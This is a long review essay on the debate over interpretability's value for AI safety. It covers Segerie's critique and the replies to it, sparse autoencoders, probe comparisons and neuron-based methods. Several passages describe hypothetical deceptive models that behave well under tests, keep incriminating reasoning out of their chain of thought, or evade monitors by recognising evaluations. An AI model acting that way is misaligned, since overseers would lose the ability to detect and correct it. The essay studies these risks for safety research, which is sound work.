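# The debate over interpretability's value for AI safety since Segerie's 2023 critique

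## What Segerie claimed in 2023 and how researchers first replied

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts and algorithms a person can understand. Many researchers in the field hope it will make advanced AI safer. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that almost none of the reasons they give for this hope are sound, and that the field was attracting too many people.

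Interpretability research exists because nobody writes the program that a neural network runs. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and the method it ends up using is somewhere in those numbers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks can learn capabilities without their developers understanding them.

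While a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Some patterns in the activations seem to correspond to concepts, which researchers call features. They usually picture a feature as a direction $v$. If the activations at one point in the network form a vector $a$, the dot product $v \cdot a$ measures how strongly the concept is present.

Finding features is only part of mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, describes the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. A well-known small-scale attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues. The small language model GPT-2 continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out which components make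 it prefer "Mary" to "John" by altering activations inside the model and watching how the output changed. Researchers call a set of connected components like this a circuit.

A linear probe is a much simpler tool. To find out whether a model represents a statement as true, a researcher runs hundreds of statements through it, half true and half false, and records the activations $a$ for each. She then fits weights $w$ and a threshold $b$ so that $w \cdot a > b$ for the true statements and not for the false ones. The result is a classifier for one property. It doesn't show how the model computes that property or whether the model uses it.

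Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The outputs include its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

A theory of impact states how a line of research would reduce the risk from AI, for example by finding deceptive models before release and holding them back. The general claim that it is good to understand things is too vague to count. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had collected 19 theories of impact in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, from forecasting the abilities of future models to giving regulators tools for audits. Segerie set out to criticise that list, then widened the critique to interpretability research as a whole.

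### The claims

Segerie published his post on 17 August 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much of the debate over AI safety takes place. Eight of its claims are specific enough to check against later events.

1. Whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. The people who audited models in 2023 did so by prompting them and reading the replies. Andy Zou and colleagues had just broken the safeguards of leading chatbots without interpreting anything inside them, and Segerie suspected that interpretability researchers would have caused a sensation with the same result.

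2. Interpretability explains phenomena after someone has found them and does not predict future systems. His main example was grokking, in which a network that has merely memorised its training examples begins, after much more training, to get new ones right. Researchers saw this happen first and looked inside the network afterwards. He asked readers for counterexamples.

3. Auditing a model for deception through its internals is out of reach, and a laboratory that did discover deception would more likely do it by prompting. The worry here is a model that behaves well under supervision because good behaviour serves some other aim. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had ranked interpretability tools on eight levels, of which only the top two would help against such a model. Segerie put the field at level two.

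4. Enumerative safety is doomed. This is the idea of showing a model safe by listing all its features and finding none that is dangerous. Segerie's chief objection was that no feature is dangerous taken singly: one that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. Danger comes from how the parts combine and from what the model does in the world. (He also doubted that anyone could complete the list.)

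5. People can read little new knowledge out of a model's internals. Researchers who probed AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, had looked only for concepts that the conventional engine Stockfish already contained, and they learned nothing new about chess. Go players do learn from Go programs, but by studying the moves.

6. Models will probably reason in readable English, which is easier to monitor than activations. Segerie did not think a network could plan a takeover in a single forward pass, that is, one run through its layers. A long plan would have to pass through written text. Fabien Roger, who had worked out this hypothesis in detail, gave it 20%; Segerie put it nearer 60%.

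7. Interpretability may do harm, by aiding capabilities and by giving false assurance. Engineers have clear measures of whether a model got faster or better and no clear measure of whether it got safer, so he expected them to turn any insight into performance first. As for assurance, he cited evidence that most techniques for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision mislead their users.

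8. Too many junior researchers choose it. At ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many people as other technical ones. Segerie blamed himself in part, having steered students towards it.

Some of these claims are more lasting than others. An observation about the tools of 2023, such as the absence of any successful prediction, could go out of date in a year. The objection to enumerative safety would still apply even to a perfect list of features, because one would still have to show that harmless-looking parts add up to a harmless whole.

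Segerie wrote at the top of his critique that he had deliberately erred towards claims that were too strong, so that readers would dispute particular points. He has since graded his claims and marked some of them wrong. He called interpretability research "commendable" and wanted some of it to continue. He also liked two of its more speculative uses: finding a model's goal and replacing it with a better one, and training models to behave well when researchers disturb their activations.

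Much of Segerie's case was that people working on interpretability could do more good elsewhere. He thought coordination between governments and laboratories mattered more than any technical method. He pointed out that physicists understand atomic bombs completely, yet the bombs are still dangerous. So a reader who expects little from regulation can accept several of his complaints about interpretability and still decide to work on it.

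### The replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the highest-rated reply on the Alignment Forum, and he objected to the method of the whole post. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its applications. He thought alignment researchers too often reason backwards from a desired outcome and too rarely follow lines of work that give quick feedback from reality. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was reason enough to pursue it. He also argued that Segerie's own goal of AI that is "safe by design" requires knowing what goes on inside networks.

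Segerie answered that the appeal to unforeseeable benefits would justify any research, so one still has to examine the particular agenda and its difficulties. Ngo replied that he did have a criterion, which was to look for deep problems with striking phenomena and rapid feedback. He argued that interpretability meets it and that a stricter test would have ruled out almost all great science.

I̶n̶t̶e̶r̶p̶r̶e̶t̶a̶b̶i̶l̶i̶t̶y̶

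 research can meet that criterion and still leave open how many people should do it. Here the two were closer than they sounded, since Ngo agreed that junior researchers probably gave the subject too much weight. (ARENA's organiser did not. He replied that the final projects were there to teach engineering, and that he himself had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety work.) Another commenter on Segerie's post pressed the gap between understanding and use with the case of superconductors: a physicist may learn how one works and still spend decades failing to design one that is cheap to make.

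Hubinger's reply focused on detecting deception, which Segerie considered the field's main motive. Segerie had quoted him on how hard this is to do with interpretability tools. Hubinger answered that the alternatives are even harder. He argued that a model can be deceptive without showing it legibly in its chain of thought. If the deception did show there, developers would have to train it away, and the model might only learn to keep it out of the text. With good enough interpretability tools, developers could instead select for the kind of thinking they want.

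That last step is open to an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, whom Segerie had already quoted. Yudkowsky argued that training a model against the thoughts we can read favours thoughts we can't read. The objection applies to activations as well as text. Hubinger's argument is stronger where developers use the tools only to check a model, not to train it.

He had argued for such checks in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. Behavioural tests suit capabilities, because a model will struggle to hide an ability that developers have specifically trained it to show, but they suit alignment badly, because a model with bad aims can behave well during the test. Hubinger wanted developers to show that they understood why a model behaves as it does, with stricter requirements for more capable models. If governments came to rely on evaluations, interpretability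 would be necessary to make those evaluations good.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, agreed with more of the critique but applied it only to mechanistic interpretability. He used the term for bottom-up research, which starts from neurons or circuits and builds towards an account of the whole model. He thought this work probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. He saw a clearer path to usefulness for top-down methods, such as a linear probe for deception, which target a high-level property of the model directly and could be useful with much less understanding.

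Greenblatt also described what ambitious success would look like. Researchers would divide a model into parts, pick one at random, and almost always be able to give an explanation that captured 90% of the optimisation training had put into it. For a whole model, that is roughly enough understanding to build an AI as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. He allowed the explanation to be at most a thousand times shorter than the model, so explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

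The field was far from this. Published explanations, even of hand-picked parts, typically gave worse performance than a far smaller model would. One of the best-known studies, of neurons that detect curves in images, accounted for about half of the relevant performance. Greenblatt estimated that this was well under 10% of the optimisation, since the last gains in performance require the most training.

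Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, defended interpretability on more modest grounds, as a way to create tools that other safety methods could build on. For example, two AI systems debating a question before a human judge might criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Shah also favoured trying interpretability on practical tasks, even where other methods worked better at the time, because researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at the task and discover their mistake.

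He then pointed out that two of Segerie's objections apply to any technique for building aligned models: that it might advance capabilities, and that training against one's own detector is dangerous. Segerie largely conceded this. He replied that he did think most alignment work was less important than governance, and that he had picked interpretability as "a comparatively narrow target to train my writing".

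### What would count as evidence

Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of the thinking of one of the field's founders, had already described a test for detecting hidden flaws. In Olah's "auditing game", one team plants a flaw in a model and another uses interpretability tools to look for it. Olah hoped that success against an opponent would carry over to real alignment problems. To answer Segerie, though, the game needs a third team with the same amount of time and only black-box methods. If that team finds the flaw just as quickly, Segerie's first claim still stands.

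To show that interpretability can forecast behaviour, someone would have to predict a change in a model's behaviour from its internals and publish the prediction before anyone saw the change. One clear case would be the counterexample Segerie asked for, though it would take a series of them to make interpretability a dependable way to predict new systems. Interpretability would provide new knowledge if an expert learned something from a model's activations that they could not have learned from its moves or answers.

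The readability of chains of thought matters to both sides. As long as models have to write out the steps of any difficult plan, and do so honestly, Segerie has an easy alternative to interpretability. If they come to solve hard problems without visible steps, or learn to leave incriminating steps out of the text, that alternative becomes weaker and Hubinger's argument becomes stronger. Even then, someone would have to show that tools for reading activations catch what the text leaves out.

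There would be evidence of harm if engineers could trace a gain in capabilities to an interpretability result, or if a company or government relaxed its precautions because it believed researchers now understood the models. Greenblatt's standard for bottom-up work includes specific numbers, and its important condition is that researchers explain a part chosen at random or by someone else.

Ngo's argument is the hardest to test, because past disappointments cannot prove that the next discovery will be useless. A commenter sympathetic to the field suggested a rough check under the post. He said people had been making much the same case for interpretability for more than seven years, and he did not think the wins so far matched the effort.

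## Sparse autoencoders and the attempt to list a model's features

Two months after Segerie's post, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that they had used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the activations of a small language model into parts that people could mostly understand. SAEs soon dominated interpretability research. They gave enumerative safety its best chance, because they produce the kind of list it requires. Segerie later named them as his main reason for thinking better of interpretability.

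### Superposition

A layer of a network contains many neurons, each of which computes one number. The obvious way to list a model's features, noting what each neuron responds to, mostly failed in language models, though it had worked for some neurons in image models, including one that detected cars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his colleagues could make sense of a few neurons in language models, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

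The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has neurons. Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this can work. Let the activation vector $a$ have two entries, one per neuron, and give the features directions of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

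If the features are present with strengths $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, then $a = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + s_3 v_3$. To read feature 1, take the dot product $v_1 \cdot a$. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the reading picks up −0.5 of each other feature:

$$v_1 \cdot a = s_1 - 0.5\,s_2 - 0.5\,s_3$$

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the readings for features 1, 2 and 3 are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, each reads 0.5, half of what it should be. If all three are present with strength 1, the activations cancel and every reading is zero.

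So a network can use superposition as long as few features are present at once. That is plausible for language, since any one sentence touches on very few of the things a person could write about. But superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the first neuron's activation goes up for feature 1 and down for features 2 and 3, so anyone who studied it alone would see it respond to three unrelated things.

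### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small second network that tries to undo superposition without anyone telling it what the features are. It takes in an activation vector $a$ with $n$ entries and computes a code $z$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of $m$ dictionary entries, and $m$ is often 32 or more times as large as $n$. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each result up or down. The function $f$ sets negative results to zero, or in some newer designs keeps only the $k$ largest. Almost all of the $m$ numbers in $z$ end up as zero, which is why people call the code sparse. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activations from the code:

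$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and it is the SAE's guess at one of the model's features. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets, over a very large number of activations, to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

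The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. (Designs that keep only the $k$ largest entries can do without the second term.)

For the three features above, an SAE could use $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ as both its rows and its columns, with both offsets at zero. Given $a = v_2$, it would compute $z = (0, 1, 0)$ and rebuild $a$ exactly.

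The loss doesn't refer to concepts, though. Researchers hope that the pieces that best rebuild the activations, a few at a time, are the ones the model itself uses. They attach labels afterwards, usually by showing a language model the passages that activate an entry most strongly and asking what the passages have in common. They can then score each label by how well it predicts the entry's activity on other text.

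### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

The small model of 2023 had a single layer. Its SAE contained features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*). In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and by Amodei's count found over 30 million features. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic artificially increased that feature's activation, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large set for its open Gemma models.

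In 2025 Anthropic went from identifying features to tracing circuits, the pathways through which some features activate others. To do this, its researchers used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer of neurons does to its input. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature leads to the answer "Austin". Amodei wrote that his colleagues had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and that a model probably contains millions.

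In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) scored Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper against ten predictions he had published a couple of weeks earlier. The score was the number of predicted things the paper did minus the number his probabilities implied it would do. It did three, against an expected 3.7 or so, and scored −0.74. Which predictions failed matters more than this narrow miss. The paper showed that SAEs could find features relevant to safety, but not that they could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. Casper thought SAEs might well prove useful, but he complained of hand-picked demonstrations without baselines and suspected that Anthropic was overselling them.

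He also worried about how other people would use such claims. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opacity. John Carmack, who signed a letter to President Biden that made the same claim, later admitted that it was false. Commenters under Casper's post mostly blamed the firm, because Anthropic's researchers had listed what they couldn't do.

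### Can anyone complete the list?

Enumerative safety works only if researchers can find all of a model's features, label each one correctly, and tell from individual features whether the model is dangerous.

Amodei's own figures suggest that the list of features is far from complete. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would cover at most about 3% of them. The billion is a guess that nobody can check, because nobody has the true list for a real model.

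Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by constructing activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time. They then trained SAEs of four designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When all the features were equally common, a design that keeps a fixed number of entries for every input recovered 99.9% of them. Another design recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

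Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far rarer than others, as they seem to be in real models. The best design now recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so they would have looked equally good by reconstruction, the measure researchers usually use. The features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. This is a problem for a safety case, because a model that behaves badly only in unusual circumstances might well do so through features that are rarely active. Still, the large differences between designs suggest that some of the failure is fixable.

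An entry can also respond weakly to many passages that fit its label, even if the label describes the passages that activate it most strongly. A commenter under Casper's post examined an entry in Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had labelled as AI becoming uncontrollable and endangering humanity. Some passages clearly about this subject barely activated it. He acknowledged choosing his example selectively, but anyone using such an entry as an alarm needs it to respond every time the subject appears.

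High test scores, including a good average score for the labels, are also poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well labels predict activity, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. Training still set the rest of each SAE, so the result doesn't prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

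Even a complete list of features with perfect labels wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous. Segerie's point about guns also applies to deception. A feature for recognising deception isn't evidence that the model deceives, because an honest model needs one to follow a novel about a con artist or spot a phishing email. Segerie doubted in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that even analysing every circuit would be enough to find deception. Circuit tracing can show whether the feature contributes to the model's own answer, but only for prompts that someone has thought to trace.

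### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

An incomplete list of features could still be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make some practical task easier. In March 2025 they published the results of a test they had expected SAEs to do well on.

The task was to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user prompts to a chatbot. The researchers used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and trained on 4,046 examples. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not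 appeared in training.

An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A detector built on the single best SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 entries it could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the SAE to have the advantage there, because they thought a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

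The trouble was partly that SAEs lose information. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations.

The SAEs did help find flaws in the data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, which also helped the probe. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, though a simpler method might have found the same flaws.

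Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. They tested whether a practitioner who already had five standard methods would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They chose SAE probes for 14 tasks, and adding the probes to the five standard methods slightly lowered average test performance.

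Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on a different kind of data from the training data. SAEs gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. SAEs did seem to help find mislabelled data, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler tools. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent, but this study is larger, which makes it hard to blame DeepMind's result on an unlucky choice of task.

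DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority and later changed its interpretability strategy more widely. Smith and colleagues thought the field had put too much effort into SAEs, though they didn't call them useless. They thought that if SAEs were such a large step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they outperform other methods.

### What the defeats count against

A linear probe reads a model's activations, so its success doesn't support Segerie's claim that people can do better without looking inside. The result seems to count against SAEs, but not against reading internals in general.

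Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in an exchange he copied under the DeepMind post that a probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model. He therefore counted it as an alternative to interpretability, and thought its better performance should lower people's hopes for the field as a whole. But he also thought DeepMind had picked a poor test, since even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a probe at this task. Nanda answered that he would have accepted a narrow loss, but that a wide gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent wasn't a single concept in the model.

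Another commenter explained the second possibility. The model might have a concept that almost matches harmful intent as people define it. An SAE that found the model's concept would be worse at detecting harmful intent than a probe trained on the human definition, but it would better predict the model's behaviour. He suggested testing how well SAEs make such predictions. That would be a fairer test of understanding, though a developer who wants to block harmful requests still needs the human definition.

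Peng and colleagues tried to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts but strong at discovering concepts nobody has named. The weak uses include detecting harmful intent and steering a model towards a chosen subject. For steering, another team found that asking the model in the prompt worked better than turning up an SAE entry. Examples of discovery include learning what makes people click on a headline and what a model represents midway through a poem. A probe can't make such discoveries, because someone has to decide what it should look for before training it.

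The distinction fits the record, including the question marks in DeepMind's data. But accepting it means giving up the claim that enumerative safety depends on, which is that researchers can know their list of features is complete. An incomplete list can still help a researcher who is looking for surprises. Even for discovery, though, a commenter who replied to Marks wasn't sure that SAEs beat black-box methods, which don't require training a huge dictionary first.

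Marks saw more promise for SAEs in cases where nobody can collect the labelled examples that a probe needs. For example, it may be difficult to build a dataset that separates a model saying what it believes from a model saying what it thinks people believe. He and his colleagues had earlier removed the influence of gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions. They found the relevant SAE features and switched them off, without using any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that a much simpler technique, deleting certain words, had since done well on the same task. Another commenter doubted that labelled examples would often be unobtainable if developers put as much effort into data as into interpretability.

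### Do researchers need a dictionary at all?

All this work assumed that individual neurons were too tangled to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence. He reexamined the early image model that had persuaded many researchers, and blamed the tangle on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. He found that ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, made at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

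In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on a language model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but more neurons in total. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of a single step gets longer as models grow.

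Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme, approached the question by looking at what neurons output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they point out that a neuron adds the same vector to the model's running state whenever it is active, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed. One neuron they studied responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

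Learned dictionaries may overlap substantially with a model's neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. Retraining a transcoder from a different random start changes many of its features, mostly those that don't match a neuron. Learned features still score higher than neurons on the standard tests of interpretability, but Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on similar tests.

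In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's computation, with no further training or labelled examples. In detecting harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. These results favour training a probe when good labels are available and starting with neurons when they are not. Anyone who wants to train a dictionary of millions of entries now has to show what it adds beyond these methods.

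## Whether interpretability can be made reliable: the 2025 arguments and what the laboratories did next

In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind researchers published disappointing results with SAEs, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the field was on the verge of cracking interpretability. Two replies followed in May. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that interpretability could make AI safer but that current approaches to it would not become reliable enough to depend on. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that developers should plan on mechanistic interpretability not working at all.

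### Amodei's race against capability

Amodei made his case in roughly four steps.

1. A model's behaviour is weak evidence about whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well when people were watching. He compared behavioural testing to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.
2. A model's internals are better evidence. With good enough tools, researchers could catch it thinking deceitful or power-hungry thoughts.
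3. The tools are improving quickly. Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, meaning a scan that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models. It would look for tendencies to lie or seek power, among many other flaws.
4. AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he thought it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

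He concluded that interpretability is in a race with model capabilities, and he asked companies, academics and governments to speed it up. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly so that democracies could use some of their lead to get interpretability working. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's estimate of five to ten years from April 2025 puts the scan between 2030 and 2035. That would be too late if the "country of geniuses" arrived in 2027, even if a lead over China added two years. Anthropic's 2027 goal fits the schedule better but is more modest, since a tool that detects most problems could still miss the one that a capable model is trying to hide.

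The second step is plausible. Developers train a model mostly on what it outputs, so training has put less pressure on it to disguise its activations than its words. But Amodei also wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world situations, so researchers had no natural cases to try the tools on.

On the third step, Amodei imagined that researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, asked "So what?", and conceded that there was still a gap between theory and practical value. His main evidence that the gap was closing came from an auditing game of the kind Olah had proposed. More than one team found the planted flaw, and some of those teams got useful help from interpretability tools. This is a good reason to give investigators the tools, but a much weaker reason to expect a scan that could show that a model is safe.

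### Nanda's doubts about reliability

Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. He accepted that behaviour is weak evidence about a deceptive model, but he objected that people who make this argument hold black-box methods to a standard, roughly 99.9% reliability, that interpretability also fails to meet. He didn't expect any current line of research to meet it for systems much more intelligent than people.

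One reason is that the tools make errors. Nobody can be sure that the information an SAE loses is harmless. Because of superposition, a faint sign of deception may look the same as noise from unrelated features. Researchers also have no true list of a model's concepts to check their findings against.

The hardest problem is proving that something is absent. Researchers who find a circuit that makes a model deceive its users have learned something definite, but if they search and find none, it may not exist or they may have missed it. Nanda asked whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before the chance of having missed something stopped mattering.

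In principle, researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this by running only the part they understood and leaving out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. Nanda didn't think this would work with anything people currently call understanding. An SAE's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has noticed, in the exact strengths of its entries or in entries that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. He also worried that thousands of small rules, each sensible on its own, might combine into something nobody expected. A stricter definition of understanding might fix some of this, but the explanations published so far fall far short of even the loose definition.

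Nanda also corrected his first account of Amodei's claim. Amodei wanted to use the scan together with methods for training and aligning models, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. His essay doesn't present interpretability as the only route to safe AI. In practice the two men wanted similar things, but they disagreed over how much confidence a clean scan could ever justify.

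Nanda's conclusion was that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose that a behavioural test and an interpretability tool each miss 10% of dangerous models. The chance that a dangerous model gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{test misses}) \times P(\text{tool misses} \mid \text{test misses})$$

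If the errors are independent, the second factor is 0.1 and the two checks together miss 1%. A third independent check of the same quality would reduce this to 0.1%, meeting Nanda's 99.9% standard. But if the tool misses every model that the test misses, the second factor is 1 and the two checks together still miss 10%.

Different safety checks can easily fail on the same case. A model that recognises a test may behave as instructed until the test is over. Its transcript will then look fine, and its activations may contain no deceptive thought for an interpretability tool to detect. Developers who want to combine these checks in layers therefore need to know which failures the checks share, and they can't learn that from each check's average score, even if it is good.

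Nanda told Rob Wiblin in July 2025, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he no longer saw a realistic world in which researchers understood enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. He thought it achievable to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, which should help people muddle through if other techniques fill in the gaps. That might well catch a plan that a model has to keep returning to, but it would be less useful for catching a single brief decision to behave differently.

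A researcher in AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be scheming, agreed with most of Nanda's essay and added that detecting a deceptive model may not be enough. The developer may still have to persuade other people that the model is deceptive, and the researcher was sceptical that evidence from its internals would convince them. The developer may also need to keep using the model safely, and interpretability doesn't obviously help with that either.

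### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case for working top-down

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that bottom-up research would produce even a useful layer of defense. They started from the premise that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that a few of the parts would not have. Scientists who study such systems look for regularities at a higher level. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, for example, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought AI researchers should take the same higher-level approach.

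Their next premise is that any explanation of a leading model short enough for a person to grasp must leave a lot out. The model's weights fill terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers should have been able to build a far smaller model. Such an explanation will omit the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the cases in which a system does something dangerous.

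Compressing a terabyte to a kilobyte is a billionfold reduction, which is more than anyone needs. Greenblatt's standard for ambitious interpretability allowed explanations a thousandth of the model's length. Nobody could memorise an explanation that long, but researchers could search it, divide it among themselves and have software check parts of it.

A narrow question about an enormous system may also have a short answer. No paragraph can explain the millions of lines of code in a web browser, but the question of whether it sends saved passwords to a particular address has a yes-or-no answer. One example is enough to prove a "yes", but proving a "no" may require checking everything the browser could do, which is Nanda's problem of proving absence. The compression premise is therefore a weak objection to looking for a particular fault, but a strong objection to treating a short explanation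 as proof that a model is safe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the record. They go through about a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is saliency maps, the pixel-highlighting techniques that Segerie had also criticised. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when some of the classifier's layers were set to random values, so they can't have been showing what the classifier had learned. That is a devastating result for saliency maps. But saliency maps never tried to recover a network's algorithms, and their failure says little about research that does. (The partly random SAEs that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones are a more worrying parallel.)

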